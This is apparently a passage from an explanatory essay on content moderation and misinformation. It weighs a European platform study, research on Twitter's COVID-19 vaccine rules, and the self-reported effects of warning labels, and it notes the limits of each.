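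The opposing case is that false content spreads when platforms do little. Science Feedback's *SIMODS Report 2* (2026), the independent European study that found so much misinformation on TikTok, attributes the persistence of misleading content to how major platforms are designed and run. It found that accounts that repeatedly share misleading content gained followers on X about 3.5 times as fast as high-credibility accounts, but it found no significant difference on most other platforms. X's recommendations, its weaker moderation and changes in who uses it could all contribute to the gap, and the growth figures don't show how much each contributed.

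More moderation does not reliably reduce misinformation either. *Explaining Twitter's inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic* followed communities that posted about vaccines. The share of tweets from vaccine-sceptical communities rose from roughly 25 per cent before Twitter introduced its rules to roughly 60 per cent by the end of 2022. Their retweets also rose, from about one per 500 followers to one per 200. The study compared these trends with projections from earlier data and with pro-vaccine accounts, which gives stronger evidence than a simple before-and-after comparison. However, the vaccine campaign and mandates also changed the debate, and nobody can observe what would have happened without moderation.

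Moran suggests that penalties can backfire because followers may see a suspension as a "badge of honor" and quickly move to the person's new account. Twitter reported better results for labels, a milder measure. Paudel and colleagues cite the company's report that labels in late 2021 reduced replies by 13 per cent, retweets by 10 per cent and likes by 15 per cent. These effects are modest and self-reported. But a label leaves the post online, so labelling a lawful post by mistake does less damage to speech than wrongly removing it.
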